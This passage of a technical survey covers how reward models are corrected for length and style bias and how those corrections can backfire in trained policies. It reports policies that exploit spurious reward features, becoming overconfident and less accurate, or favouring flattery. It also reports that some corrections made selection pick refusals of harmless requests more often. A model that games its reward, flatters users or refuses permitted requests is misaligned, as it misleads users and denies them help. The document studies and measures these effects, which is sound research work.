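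Small, random differences in content do less damage. In a log-linear simulation, Moya and colleagues gave ties a content variance of 0.1 and a surface variance of 5, and the spurious weights still shrank much as predicted. In the first row of the earlier weight table, making half of the pairs ties of this kind would lower the weight on content from 0.40 to 0.36. If content varied as much in the ties as in ordinary pairs, that weight would fall to 0.20. The simulation assumes that content and surface differences are independent. But shortening an answer tends to remove content, so ties made by shortening can add to the correlation behind leakage.

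Finding ties with a judge instead of an editor has a similar limit. A commenter on the team's blog post, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, described a careful judge who makes mistakes similar to a hasty one's. If both overrate length, a long answer with an error may tie with a shorter correct one, as in the last row of the table above. The team agreed that tie training cannot improve a model beyond the judgment used to find the ties. The theory also doesn't cover RRM's ties between two off-topic answers, because those answers generally differ in content.

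*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reweights existing preference pairs instead of editing answers. The weights depend on each pair's estimated effect on a reward model's losses on RM-Bench. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the Hard part of RM-Bench, where style is misleading, and fell by 14.0 points on the Easy part, where style helps. It fell by 1.5 points on pairs with matching styles, so the model relied less on style without becoming better at judging content.

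## When the perturbation removes information that matters

Removing length and style bias can make a reward model less accurate where style helps, because length and formatting often come with something the reader wants. A complete procedure takes more words than an incomplete one, and numbered steps make it easier to follow. A perturbation that stops the model from rewarding length and lists can therefore also stop it from rewarding completeness, structure or detail that the user asked for.

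### Four answers to one request

Suppose a user asks how to change a flat tire and wants every step. The table shows how three reward models would rank four answers. The length-loving model scores answers by length alone, the length-blind model judges content perfectly and ignores length, and the well-calibrated model also applies a small penalty for wasted reading time.

| Answer | Words | Length-loving | Length-blind | Well-calibrated |
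|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and concise | 90 | 3rd | tied 1st | 1st |
| Complete, padded with remarks about road trips | 230 | 1st | tied 1st | 2nd |
| Short, never says to loosen the nuts before lifting the car | 60 | 4th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Long, tells the user to put the jack under the oil pan | 210 | 2nd | 4th | 4th |

The model that favors long answers makes a dangerous mistake about the jack, but it does score the complete, concise answer above the one with a missing step, only because the complete answer is 30 words longer. Real reward models assess content imperfectly and may use length as a partial signal of completeness. If training removes this reliance on length without improving how well the model assesses content, the model may no longer distinguish these two answers. The linear example had the same trade-off when the measure of quality was noisy.

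A correction for length bias can also overshoot and teach the reward model to favor short answers. The model would then rank an answer with a missing step above the complete one.

### How much of length's effect is information

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* separates desirability, which does not depend on length, from information mass. It estimates information mass with conditional entropy, which measures how much the answer adds given the prompt. GPT-4 wrote answers to 805 instructions from AlpacaEval and also judged them. Repeating an answer three times tripled its length but added no information, and its win rate against the original fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost, while answers that covered the topic more thoroughly won.

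People compared each of a subset of the same answers with GPT-4's ordinary answer, then with a reference answer that GPT-4 had written in the same length range as the answer being judged, such as 200 to 400 words.

| GPT-4's answer | Human win rate against ordinary answers | Human win rate against answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |

Matching the lengths moves both win rates about halfway to 50%. The remaining gap could come from differences in content or from length differences within a range. Either way, people preferred the ordinary answer to the concise one in roughly nine out of ten comparisons, and a reward model that scored the two answers equally would miss that preference.

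Ten reward models also scored these answers. Every model scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest, with averages of 4.09 for detailed answers, 3.23 for ordinary ones and 1.16 for concise ones. The paper describes this as length bias, but people ranked the three kinds of answer in the same order. The gaps between them are more informative than the order. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the human win rates correspond to a gap of 2.1 points between concise and ordinary answers and 0.5 points between ordinary and detailed ones. The second gap is 22% as large as the first for people, compared with 41% for the reward models. This is a rough comparison of averages, but it suggests that the reward models overvalued the extra detail in the detailed answers more than they overvalued detail in general.

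Adjusting for length after the fact can go wrong in the same way. With GPT-4 as the judge, AlpacaEval's length-adjusted win rate for the concise answers was 35.2%, compared with 10.8% when people judged them. For answers prompted to be detailed, relevant and logical, the rates were 49.4% and 66.7%. The large adjusted gains reported for methods such as RRM may therefore come partly from leaving out detail that readers would have valued.

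People don't always want more detail. When a prompt asked only whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer with more than 500 words of reasoning, while people chose a much shorter one.

### Errors on pairs where the longer answer won

Bu and colleagues measured the harm done by uniform corrections on WebGPT. They called a test pair "length-sensitive" if annotators had chosen the longer answer and "length-neutral" if they had chosen the shorter one. The split depends only on which answer won, although the names suggest a property of the prompt. The table also includes ODIN, a method that separates length from quality.

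| Reward model | Errors when the longer answer won | Errors when the shorter answer won | Length-reward correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.5% | 64.2% | 0.51 |
| Length-balanced data | 44.3% | 37.2% | −0.11 |
| ODIN | 45.1% | 39.1% | −0.07 |
| Prompt-dependent weight | 30.5% | 46.6% | −0.02 |

Balancing and ODIN more than doubled the errors on pairs where annotators had favored the longer answer. Some increase is unavoidable, because a model that relies less on length usually makes more of these errors and fewer of the opposite kind. But both corrected models do worse when the longer answer is right than when the shorter one is. This and the negative correlations indicate that they lean toward short answers.

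The published error rates aren't fully consistent with the overall accuracies given earlier. Together they should imply the same share of test pairs won by the longer answer in every row, but the implied share ranges from 50% to 61%. If the share is 55.7%, as Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT, the error rates imply accuracies of 60.7%, 58.8%, 57.6% and 62.4%. These are in the same order as the published accuracies, so the main conclusion holds.

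The prompt-dependent weight is Bu and colleagues' own remedy. For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward model computes

score = quality(x, y) + weight(x) · length_score(x, y).

All three parts read the same internal representation of the text. The main loss trains the combined score to predict the preference label, and further losses give each part its role:

- The quality score and the length score must each predict the label alone.
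- A correlation term pushes the quality score toward zero correlation with the token count and the length score toward a high one.
- An orthogonality term keeps the two scores from using the same direction in the internal representation.

Suppose the length scores of two answers differ by one point. If the model gives the tire request a weight of 0.5, the longer answer gains half a point. If it gives a request for a single fact a weight of 0, length has no effect. The bonus depends on the request, but any long answer to that request receives it, including the padded one and the one with the misplaced jack. The quality score, which is trained not to depend on length, has to separate those answers from a good long one.

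Bu and colleagues checked that the weight adapts sensibly by lengthening one answer in each pair and shortening the other, then doing the reverse, and measuring how much accuracy changed. Across four forum topics, including baking and legal advice, their model's sensitivity to length followed the human pattern more closely than the ordinary model's or ODIN's did.

The earlier one-point gain over the ordinary model was measured with Vicuna-7B as the base model. The table below gives accuracy in four more settings. The first two use WebGPT with other base models, and the last two test on other datasets.

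| Setting | Ordinary | Length-balanced data | ODIN | Prompt-dependent weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 63.3% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 64.5% | 61.0% | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| rm-static | 63.4% | 63.3% | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| Stack | 60.7% | 54.2% | 54.4% | 59.1% |

The prompt-dependent weight beats both uniform corrections in all four settings but beats the ordinary model in only one, so it mostly limits the damage from correcting for length.

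Policies trained with these reward models differed in a similar way. The policy from balanced data wrote answers averaging 125 in length, compared with 198 for the starting model, and it won 25% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 45%. The policy from the prompt-dependent weight averaged 228 in length, and it won 37% and lost 28%. That lead could be due to chance, because every percentage reported for the two kinds of prompt is an even number, which suggests only about 50 prompts of each kind.

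### Turning up the strength

Li and colleagues tested how far a correction should go. Their method, DIR, trains a small classifier alongside the reward model. The classifier reads the difference between the reward model's internal states for the chosen and the rejected answer, and guesses whether the chosen one is longer. The reward model then minimizes

loss = preference loss + λ · length information,

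where λ sets the strength of the correction. The length information is the log-probability that the classifier gives to the true length order, minus the average log-probability it gives to the length orders of all pairs in the batch. Suppose the chosen answer is longer in half of the batch. If the classifier gives the true order a probability of 0.9, the length information is

log 0.9 − ½(log 0.9 + log 0.1) = 1.10.

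If it can only guess, giving each order 0.5, the length information is zero. (The printed loss has the opposite sign, which would strengthen the bias. The text and the results make the intended direction clear.)

The classifier can use anything that predicts length, not just the token count. An internal feature that tracks how many steps an answer contains would help the classifier predict length, so a large λ pushes the reward model to discard that feature too.

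Li and colleagues tried seven values of λ from 0.1 to 10. With weak correction, the reward model behaved much like an ordinary one. Accuracy on RewardBench peaked at λ = 1. At λ = 10, measured bias was lowest but accuracy had dropped considerably, which they call "over-correction". CoLD's length penalty showed the same pattern, and its strongest setting did worse than no correction.

The most accurate setting, λ = 1, removed little of the correlation between length and reward. On RM-Bench, the correlation was 0.468, compared with 0.533 for an ordinary reward model. A developer who strengthened the correction until the correlation reached zero would have gone far past the most accurate setting.

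RM-Bench complicates the picture, because its overall score rose slightly at λ = 10, from 69.4% to 70.2%.

| Part of RM-Bench | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (style favors the correct answer) | 88.9% | 74.9% |
| Normal (both answers have the same style) | 73.6% | 71.3% |
| Hard (style favors the wrong answer) | 47.9% | 64.4% |

(The Hard figure for λ = 1 is identical to another method's in the same published table. The other numbers in its row imply about 45.5%.)

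Stronger correction helped when style was misleading and hurt when it was informative. The small loss on Normal pairs, where the styles match, suggests that the model didn't become better at judging content. RM-Bench gives Easy and Hard pairs equal weight, as if style misled as often as it helped. Excluding Normal pairs, λ = 10 scores higher only if style is misleading in more than about 43% to 46% of pairs. In Singhal and colleagues' three datasets, the shorter answer was preferred 37% to 44% of the time. Length is only one part of style, but these shares suggest that λ = 10 would be too strong for much ordinary preference data.

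Moderate correction did much less harm. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained reward models on *HelpSteer3-Preference*, with a flattering phrase added to some answers. Correcting for length at the usual strength raised accuracy on the Hard part from 39.9% to 44.3% and lowered it by only 0.4 points on each of the other parts.

DIR was also tested on a formatting bias planted in the training data. In about 2% of the training pairs, a bold or list-formatted answer was labeled better than a plain one with the same content. An ordinary reward model trained on this data scored the bold answer higher in 89.0% of test pairs and the list higher in 92.5%. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50% for answers with identical content. With DIR, accuracy rose by 6.5 to 8.7 points in three RewardBench categories but fell from 98.3% to 93.0% in the easiest category,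 possibly because formatting had been a useful clue there.

### Letting the prompt decide when length counts

A user can specify the right length in the prompt, but this only helps if the reward model's scores depend on the prompt. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that the scores of ordinary reward models barely did. They trained six models on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-ranked conversations. The models chose the right answer 56% to 64% of the time with the real test prompts, 58% to 65% with every prompt replaced by the words "empty prompt", and 56% to 64% with randomly swapped prompts. Each model kept the same preference in at least 85% of pairs when the prompts were changed.

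The chosen answer was the longer one in 59.8% of the test pairs, so always picking the longer answer would have been about as accurate as using the models. Their accuracy was close to 50% when a prompt set a word limit that only one of two otherwise suitable answers obeyed. The models had learned to favor long answers but couldn't reliably tell when a user wanted one.

An obvious remedy is to add word limits to the training prompts and label each pair by which answer obeys. Models trained this way learned the limits quickly but became worse at judging content. Cai and colleagues therefore compare two prompts for the same answer. In the tire example, the chosen answer has 90 words and the rejected one has 60, which gives two new training pairs:

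- **For the chosen answer,** the original request wins over the same request with "50 words or less" added, because the answer breaks that limit.
- **For the rejected answer,** the request with "100 words or less" added wins over the original request, because the answer obeys that limit.

If y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected answers, x is the original prompt, and x_broken and x_met are the versions with a limit, the loss on these pairs is

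loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x_broken, y_c)) − k · log σ(r(x_met, y_r) − r(x, y_r)),

where k balances the two terms. The method also uses minimum lengths, and it keeps the original preference pairs in the training data.

Each new comparison has the same answer on both sides, so a general bonus for length cancels out, and the new pairs don't directly change it. Any reduction in length bias must therefore be indirect. Cai and colleagues suggest that training with explicit length limits teaches the model to treat length as separate from quality.

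The method needs both kinds of pair. A model trained only on pairs with broken limits can fit the data by lowering the score whenever a prompt contains a limit. Models trained this way did give lower scores even when the answer obeyed the limit. With either kind of pair alone, accuracy on word limits stayed near 50%, and accuracy on content fell almost to that of an ordinary reward model.

Even with the combination, a model could satisfy all the new pairs without counting words. It could score every answer 0 when the prompt contains a limit, and otherwise score good answers 1 and bad ones −1. Learning this shortcut would also train the model further to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones, which could explain some of the improvement in judging content. But the models also got better at following word limits, so they must have learned more than this shortcut.

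To test whether reward models judge content, Cai and colleagues (ICLR 2026) had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, making the chosen answer longer in one version and shorter in the other while trying to preserve the meaning. A model that judged by length alone would score 50%. Across the six base models, ordinary training reached 54% to 61%, ODIN 56% to 68%, and the new method 70% to 73%. They also applied the method to DPO. The resulting policies won 45% to 64% of comparisons with the models they started from, compared with 28% to 46% for ordinary DPO, and wrote shorter answers. Only the two policies based on Llama won more than half of their comparisons.

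These results concern explicit length limits, but most requests for detail don't include a number. "Give me every step" sets no minimum length, and a reward model that can check a word count may still fail to detect that the instruction about the nuts is missing.

### What the length effect should be

The right strength for a perturbation depends on the intended result, and researchers disagree about what that result should be. One possible target is no association between length and reward. The correlation penalties in CoLD and FiMi-RM push toward this target, as does DIR's length information term. It is easy to measure without new human labels, and reaching it means strengthening the perturbation until the correlation disappears. That makes sense if length varies for reasons unrelated to quality, but it over-corrects when better answers tend to be longer, as in the linear example.

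Fein and colleagues want length to have no effect once correctness is fixed, so that wordiness alone never makes a reward model prefer a wrong answer. They reject the goal of global neutrality, meaning zero correlation between length and reward across a whole benchmark, which can require the opposite change. Skywork-Llama-8B scored wordy but correct math answers too low, and their correction raised its benchmark-wide correlation from 0.27 to 0.31, which is worse by the standard of global neutrality. For the older DeBERTa model, which over-rewarded length, the same kind of correction lowered the correlation from 0.61 to 0.07.

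With this target, a developer would set the perturbation's strength by testing counterfactual pairs and stop when the two versions get equal scores. Training on ties includes this stopping point, but training on mismatched answers doesn't, because off-topic pairs don't test whether two on-topic answers with the same content would score equally. RRM's loss of accuracy on Reasoning is one sign that training on mismatched answers can remove too much.

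Deciding what to hold fixed is difficult. The result of a math solution is either right or wrong, but the short tire answer leaves out a step without saying anything false. If the developer held only the truth of each statement fixed and labeled the short answer a tie with the complete one, the reward model would learn that completeness doesn't matter. The edits would also have to preserve every needed step. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing.

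Bu and colleagues instead want reward models to reproduce the length effect that human raters show. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, where the extra length was not meant to add content, people usually preferred the shorter version, but they strongly preferred GPT-4's ordinary answers to its concise ones. To match these preferences, the strength of a perturbation would have to vary across prompts and edits, and be weaker where extra words inform the reader than where they add nothing.

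Estimating the human effect also takes more data than most studies have collected. With about 100 pairs, the 33.7% win rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues found for longer versions has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 43%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the right penalty for the longer version could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.1 points.

Raters can also be wrong. A rater who doesn't have time to check every step may take length as a sign of care. If raters overlooked the jack under the oil pan because the answer seemed thorough, a reward model that matched their preferences would repeat the mistake.

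## What a trained policy does with the corrected reward

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers. A policy trained against that reward model learns to produce whatever answers score highest, and these may be quite different from the test answers. The policy can therefore become biased even if the reward model passed a bias test.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues study this problem for corrections that target one bias at a time. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the best policy for a given reward satisfies

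trained probability of an answer ∝ starting probability · e^(score / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 1 and one answer scores 2 points higher than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by e², or about 7.4. The result depends on the scores and on what the starting policy tends to write, and a fixed test measures only the scores.

Suppose the test answers come from many models, and the short ones sound no more confident than the long ones. Suppose also that the starting policy's short answers mostly leave out caveats. Once the reward stops favoring length, this policy will write more short answers and sound more confident, even though the reward model's weight on confidence hasn't changed.

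### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies trained from the same starting point, one with the original reward and one with the corrected reward. They look at how the policies differ in true quality and in spurious features that the correction did not target.

| Outcome | True quality | Other spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Better | Unchanged |
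| Success with a side effect | Better | At least one changes |
| Substitution of another bias | The same or worse | At least one changes |
| Over-correction | Worse | Unchanged |
| No effect | The same | Unchanged |

Over-correction here is judged by the quality of the policy's answers, whereas the earlier fixed tests measured the reward model's accuracy. Substitution is defined very broadly, so any change in another feature counts, even a welcome one. For example, a correction that lowered quality and also made the policy less flattering would count as substitution.

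The outcome can also depend on the data used for the correction, for example on whether the developer measures length bias on human labels or on an AI judge's labels.

### Why a fixed test can't tell them apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the test answers alone can distinguish the first four outcomes. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, but different outcomes. Accuracy, correlation with length and any other score based on those answers are identical in all four cases, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer.

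The example has three features: length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone. The original reward model adds up all three, and the corrected one adds up only confidence and quality. The features are uncorrelated in the test answers. The four cases differ only in how length correlates with the other two features in the starting policy's answers.

If the features are normally distributed with variance 1, dropping length from the score changes the trained policy's average confidence by −(correlation of length and confidence) / β. The same formula with quality in place of confidence gives the change in quality. The table uses β = 1.

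| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Over-correction |

In the last row, the starting policy's longer answers tend to be better, so rewarding length had also been raising quality. In the third row, confidence falls, so "substitution" hardly describes the outcome. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, as in a policy whose short answers leave out caveats, confidence would rise by 0.5 and the outcome would still be called "substitution".

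Fixed tests also miss changes of scale. Doubling every score leaves all rankings the same, but the policy then behaves as if the developer had halved β. Corrections often change the spread of the scores, and this alone can make a policy move further from its starting point or stay closer to it.

The theorem rules out a fixed test that is always right, but fixed tests can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models, in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with the results of PPO. A test is more useful if its answers come from the starting policy, because developers can then weight each answer by e^(score / β) to estimate what the trained policy will do. The estimate is poor when training favors answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

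A companion theorem states that developers can always identify the outcome if they measure true quality and every relevant spurious feature in the answers of both trained policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, developers need a stand-in for true quality and their list of features will be incomplete, so they can establish at most that no substitution occurred among the features they measured.

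### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

To look for substitution, Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. The reward came from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested for length bias. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and trained with four random seeds at each setting.

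They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, and asked them to state the probability that each answer was right. They also used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The AUROC row gives the chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that stated confidence did not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

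| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

With the stronger penalty, answers became shorter as intended, but the policy also became more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. Training without a penalty had neither effect, so the penalty is the likely cause. The MMLU score held steady, which suggests that the model didn't lose general ability. The rate at which the policy changed its answer when the user objected, a measure of flattery, didn't change significantly.

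Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution, in which the policy makes up for lost length by sounding more certain. The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for this mechanism. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the stronger penalty is wide (0.29 to 0.52) but lies below the interval without a penalty (0.53 to 0.58). The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four fifths of that growth came from lower accuracy. The team did not check whether the reward model rewarded confidence in these answers, or whether the policy refused more questions.

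There was also little length bias to correct. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because the team capped them at 256 tokens during training. The stronger penalty made answers much shorter than they were before training. The weaker one kept them near their original length and had no statistically clear effect on accuracy or confidence, although four runs may be too few to detect one. The experiment may therefore be better evidence of the harm from making answers too short than of the harm from removing a length bias.

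*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang et al., 2025) fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. Across five reward models, this lowered the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to many prompts were pooled. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average rose from 0.103 to 0.116, with most of the models now scoring shorter answers higher. On math problems, the accuracy of the answers that the AllenAI model selected fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the results for the other four models changed by at most 0.6 points.

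### From a penalty to perturbed data

Both experiments corrected the scores of a finished reward model instead of retraining one on perturbed data. The argument about fixed tests still applies to a retrained reward model, because the four-case example doesn't depend on how the scores were corrected. A reward model trained on perturbed pairs would lead to the same four outcomes if it added confidence and quality and ignored length.

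The argument is weaker for DPO. Lamparth and colleagues prove their negative result for corrections applied to the reward implied by a trained policy. They expect it to hold when developers change the preference data and retrain, but they don't prove it. Their companion result covers retraining because it depends only on the two policies.

Unlike a length penalty, retraining lets the reward model's other weights change, which can also cause a problem. Suppose the linear example has a third feature, confidence, with the same hidden cause as quality and length. Every constant is still 1, including the noise on quality.

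| | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Weight on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Exact length penalty | 0.57 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Retraining with unlimited noise on length | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |

After retraining, confidence counts for a third as much as quality, up from a quarter, because the regression now relies more on confidence in place of length. A fixed test would reveal this shift only if it measured confidence as well as length.

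How much a policy can shift to exploiting other features depends on how the training data was perturbed. Using answers mismatched to their prompts leaves the policy fewer features to exploit than editing length alone, because it also weakens the reward for other features that don't depend on the prompt, such as a confident tone.

Researchers had already seen this kind of shift in image recognition. In *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Zhiheng Li and colleagues used UrbanCars, a collection of car images in which the background and a second object usually match the label. When they suppressed a classifier's reliance on one of these shortcuts, it relied more on the other. Its accuracy drop grew on images where the other shortcut was misleading, but shrank on images where both were. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that the usual tests confirm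 only that a model avoids the shortcuts researchers already know about. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey on language models, still lists the interaction between several shortcuts as a topic for future work.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) explains the pattern with a model of training on edited examples. Each surface feature adds to the correct answer's score when it favors that answer and subtracts from it when it favors the wrong one. Suppose content contributes 1.0 points, length 0.8 and confidence 1.2. The table gives the correct answer's lead before and after edits remove the effect of length.

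| The correct answer is | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|
| Longer and less confident | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Shorter and less confident | −1.0 | −0.2 |

In the first row, length had been canceling the misleading effect of confidence, so removing length turns a right decision into a wrong one. The second row, which is the worst case, improves. Alavi proves that in this model, worst-case accuracy never falls as edits cover more features, but accuracy in other cases can fall. The weight on confidence stays the same here because the features are independent once the label is known. If they share information, as in the linear example, that weight can rise.

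The theory assumes that every training example is edited. When Alavi edited half of the examples in a simulation, just 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Most perturbation methods for reward models keep the original pairs, so both the benefit and the side effects may be smaller than the theory predicts.

Remaining surface features also make faulty edits, which change the content but keep the old label, more costly. Let p be the share of original examples in which content points to the right label, and let R be the sum of the log-odds of the uncorrected surface features. Content outweighs these features in every combination only if the share of faulty edits stays below

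(p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1).

If content is right 90% of the time and two uncorrected features are each right 70% of the time, the limit is 7%. If edits cover one of the two features, it rises to 25%.

### How the perturbation methods fare in the survey

Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on reducing reward bias and found none with enough evidence to show that its correction worked without side effects. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out side effects. The remaining thirteen either did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy or did not measure it. The table covers the survey's perturbation methods, plus Cai and colleagues' training on changed prompts and Wang and colleagues' reweighting of pairs.

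| Method | Quality of the policy | Untargeted features measured in its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Length balancing (Singhal and colleagues; Bu and colleagues) | Worse in some settings | None |
| Noisy bias-only expert (Shen and colleagues) | Better | None |
| Mismatched answers (RRM) | Better | None; length is itself a target |
| Edited answers (Kim and colleagues) | Better | None |
| Edited qualities (Crome) | Better | Length and refusals |
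| Changed prompts (Cai and colleagues) | Better | None |
| Reweighted pairs (Wang and colleagues) | Not measured | None |

The missing evidence doesn't show that these methods fail, but some of the gaps would be easy to fill. None of the 30 works measured confidence in the policy's answers, the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment. For each of RRM, Crome, and Kim and colleagues' method, the policy results come from only one family of starting models. Kim and colleagues' main test for length bias uses only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, so it can't detect a bias toward short answers.

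Two of the methods may have side effects. With Crome, best-of-N selection picked refusals to harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 points more often than with an ordinary reward model, at every N. Wang and colleagues' reweighting lowered accuracy by 44.1 points on RM-Bench's easy pairs for responding to safety-related requests. They traced the loss to their method giving less weight to training pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. The reweighting may have replaced a bias toward elaborate style with one toward short refusals.

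Hahm and colleagues went further in one respect with their keyword test of RRM, because they followed a surface feature through reinforcement learning. But RRM should have suppressed that feature, so the test doesn't show whether another one took its place.

### A test protocol for perturbed data

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on at least two starting policies and measuring features it did not target. For a perturbation method, their advice translates into the following steps:

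1. Train three reward models from the same base model with the same number of updates. One uses the original pairs, one the full perturbation, and one half as many perturbed examples.
2. Choose two starting policies from different model families. Use each reward model to select the best of 64 answers from both, which is a cheap first check.
3. Train both policies against each reward model with the same β and at least four random seeds. This takes 24 runs. For DPO, train directly on the three datasets instead.
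4. Compare the trained policies' answers to new prompts, including requests for detail, requests for brevity and factual questions.

The reward models' scores should have the same standard deviation on a fixed set of answers before policy training. Otherwise, a difference in scale could look like an effect of the perturbation.

| What to report | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Quality | Blind human comparisons, and accuracy on open questions with known answers |
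| Length | Average tokens, separately for requests that need detail and those that don't |
| Confidence | Stated probabilities compared with accuracy, and the share of answers with caveats |
| Flattery | How often the policy abandons a correct answer when the user objects |
| Format and refusals | Lists, bold type, and refusals of harmless requests |
| Distance from the start | KL divergence between the trained and starting policies |

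Multiple-choice questions alone would not have revealed the loss of accuracy in the GRPO experiment. If an AI judge replaces the human comparisons, it should not be the model that labeled the training pairs or wrote the edits, since it may share their biases. Flattery should also be measured because it can vary with length. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after accounting for the model and the prompt. This is only a correlation, but a reward that favors short answers could also favor agreeable ones.

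Each difference needs a confidence interval that reflects variation between training runs as well as between prompts. If ten independent features are tested at the 5% level and none has really changed, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear significant. A surprising shift in a single feature therefore needs to be replicated in new training runs before it is described as substitution.

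If the full perturbation lowers quality but the half-strength policies do better than the policies trained on the original pairs, the full perturbation was too strong. If the half-strength policies also do worse, the developer should try weaker versions. If none of those helps, the perturbation is probably removing information that the reward model needs.
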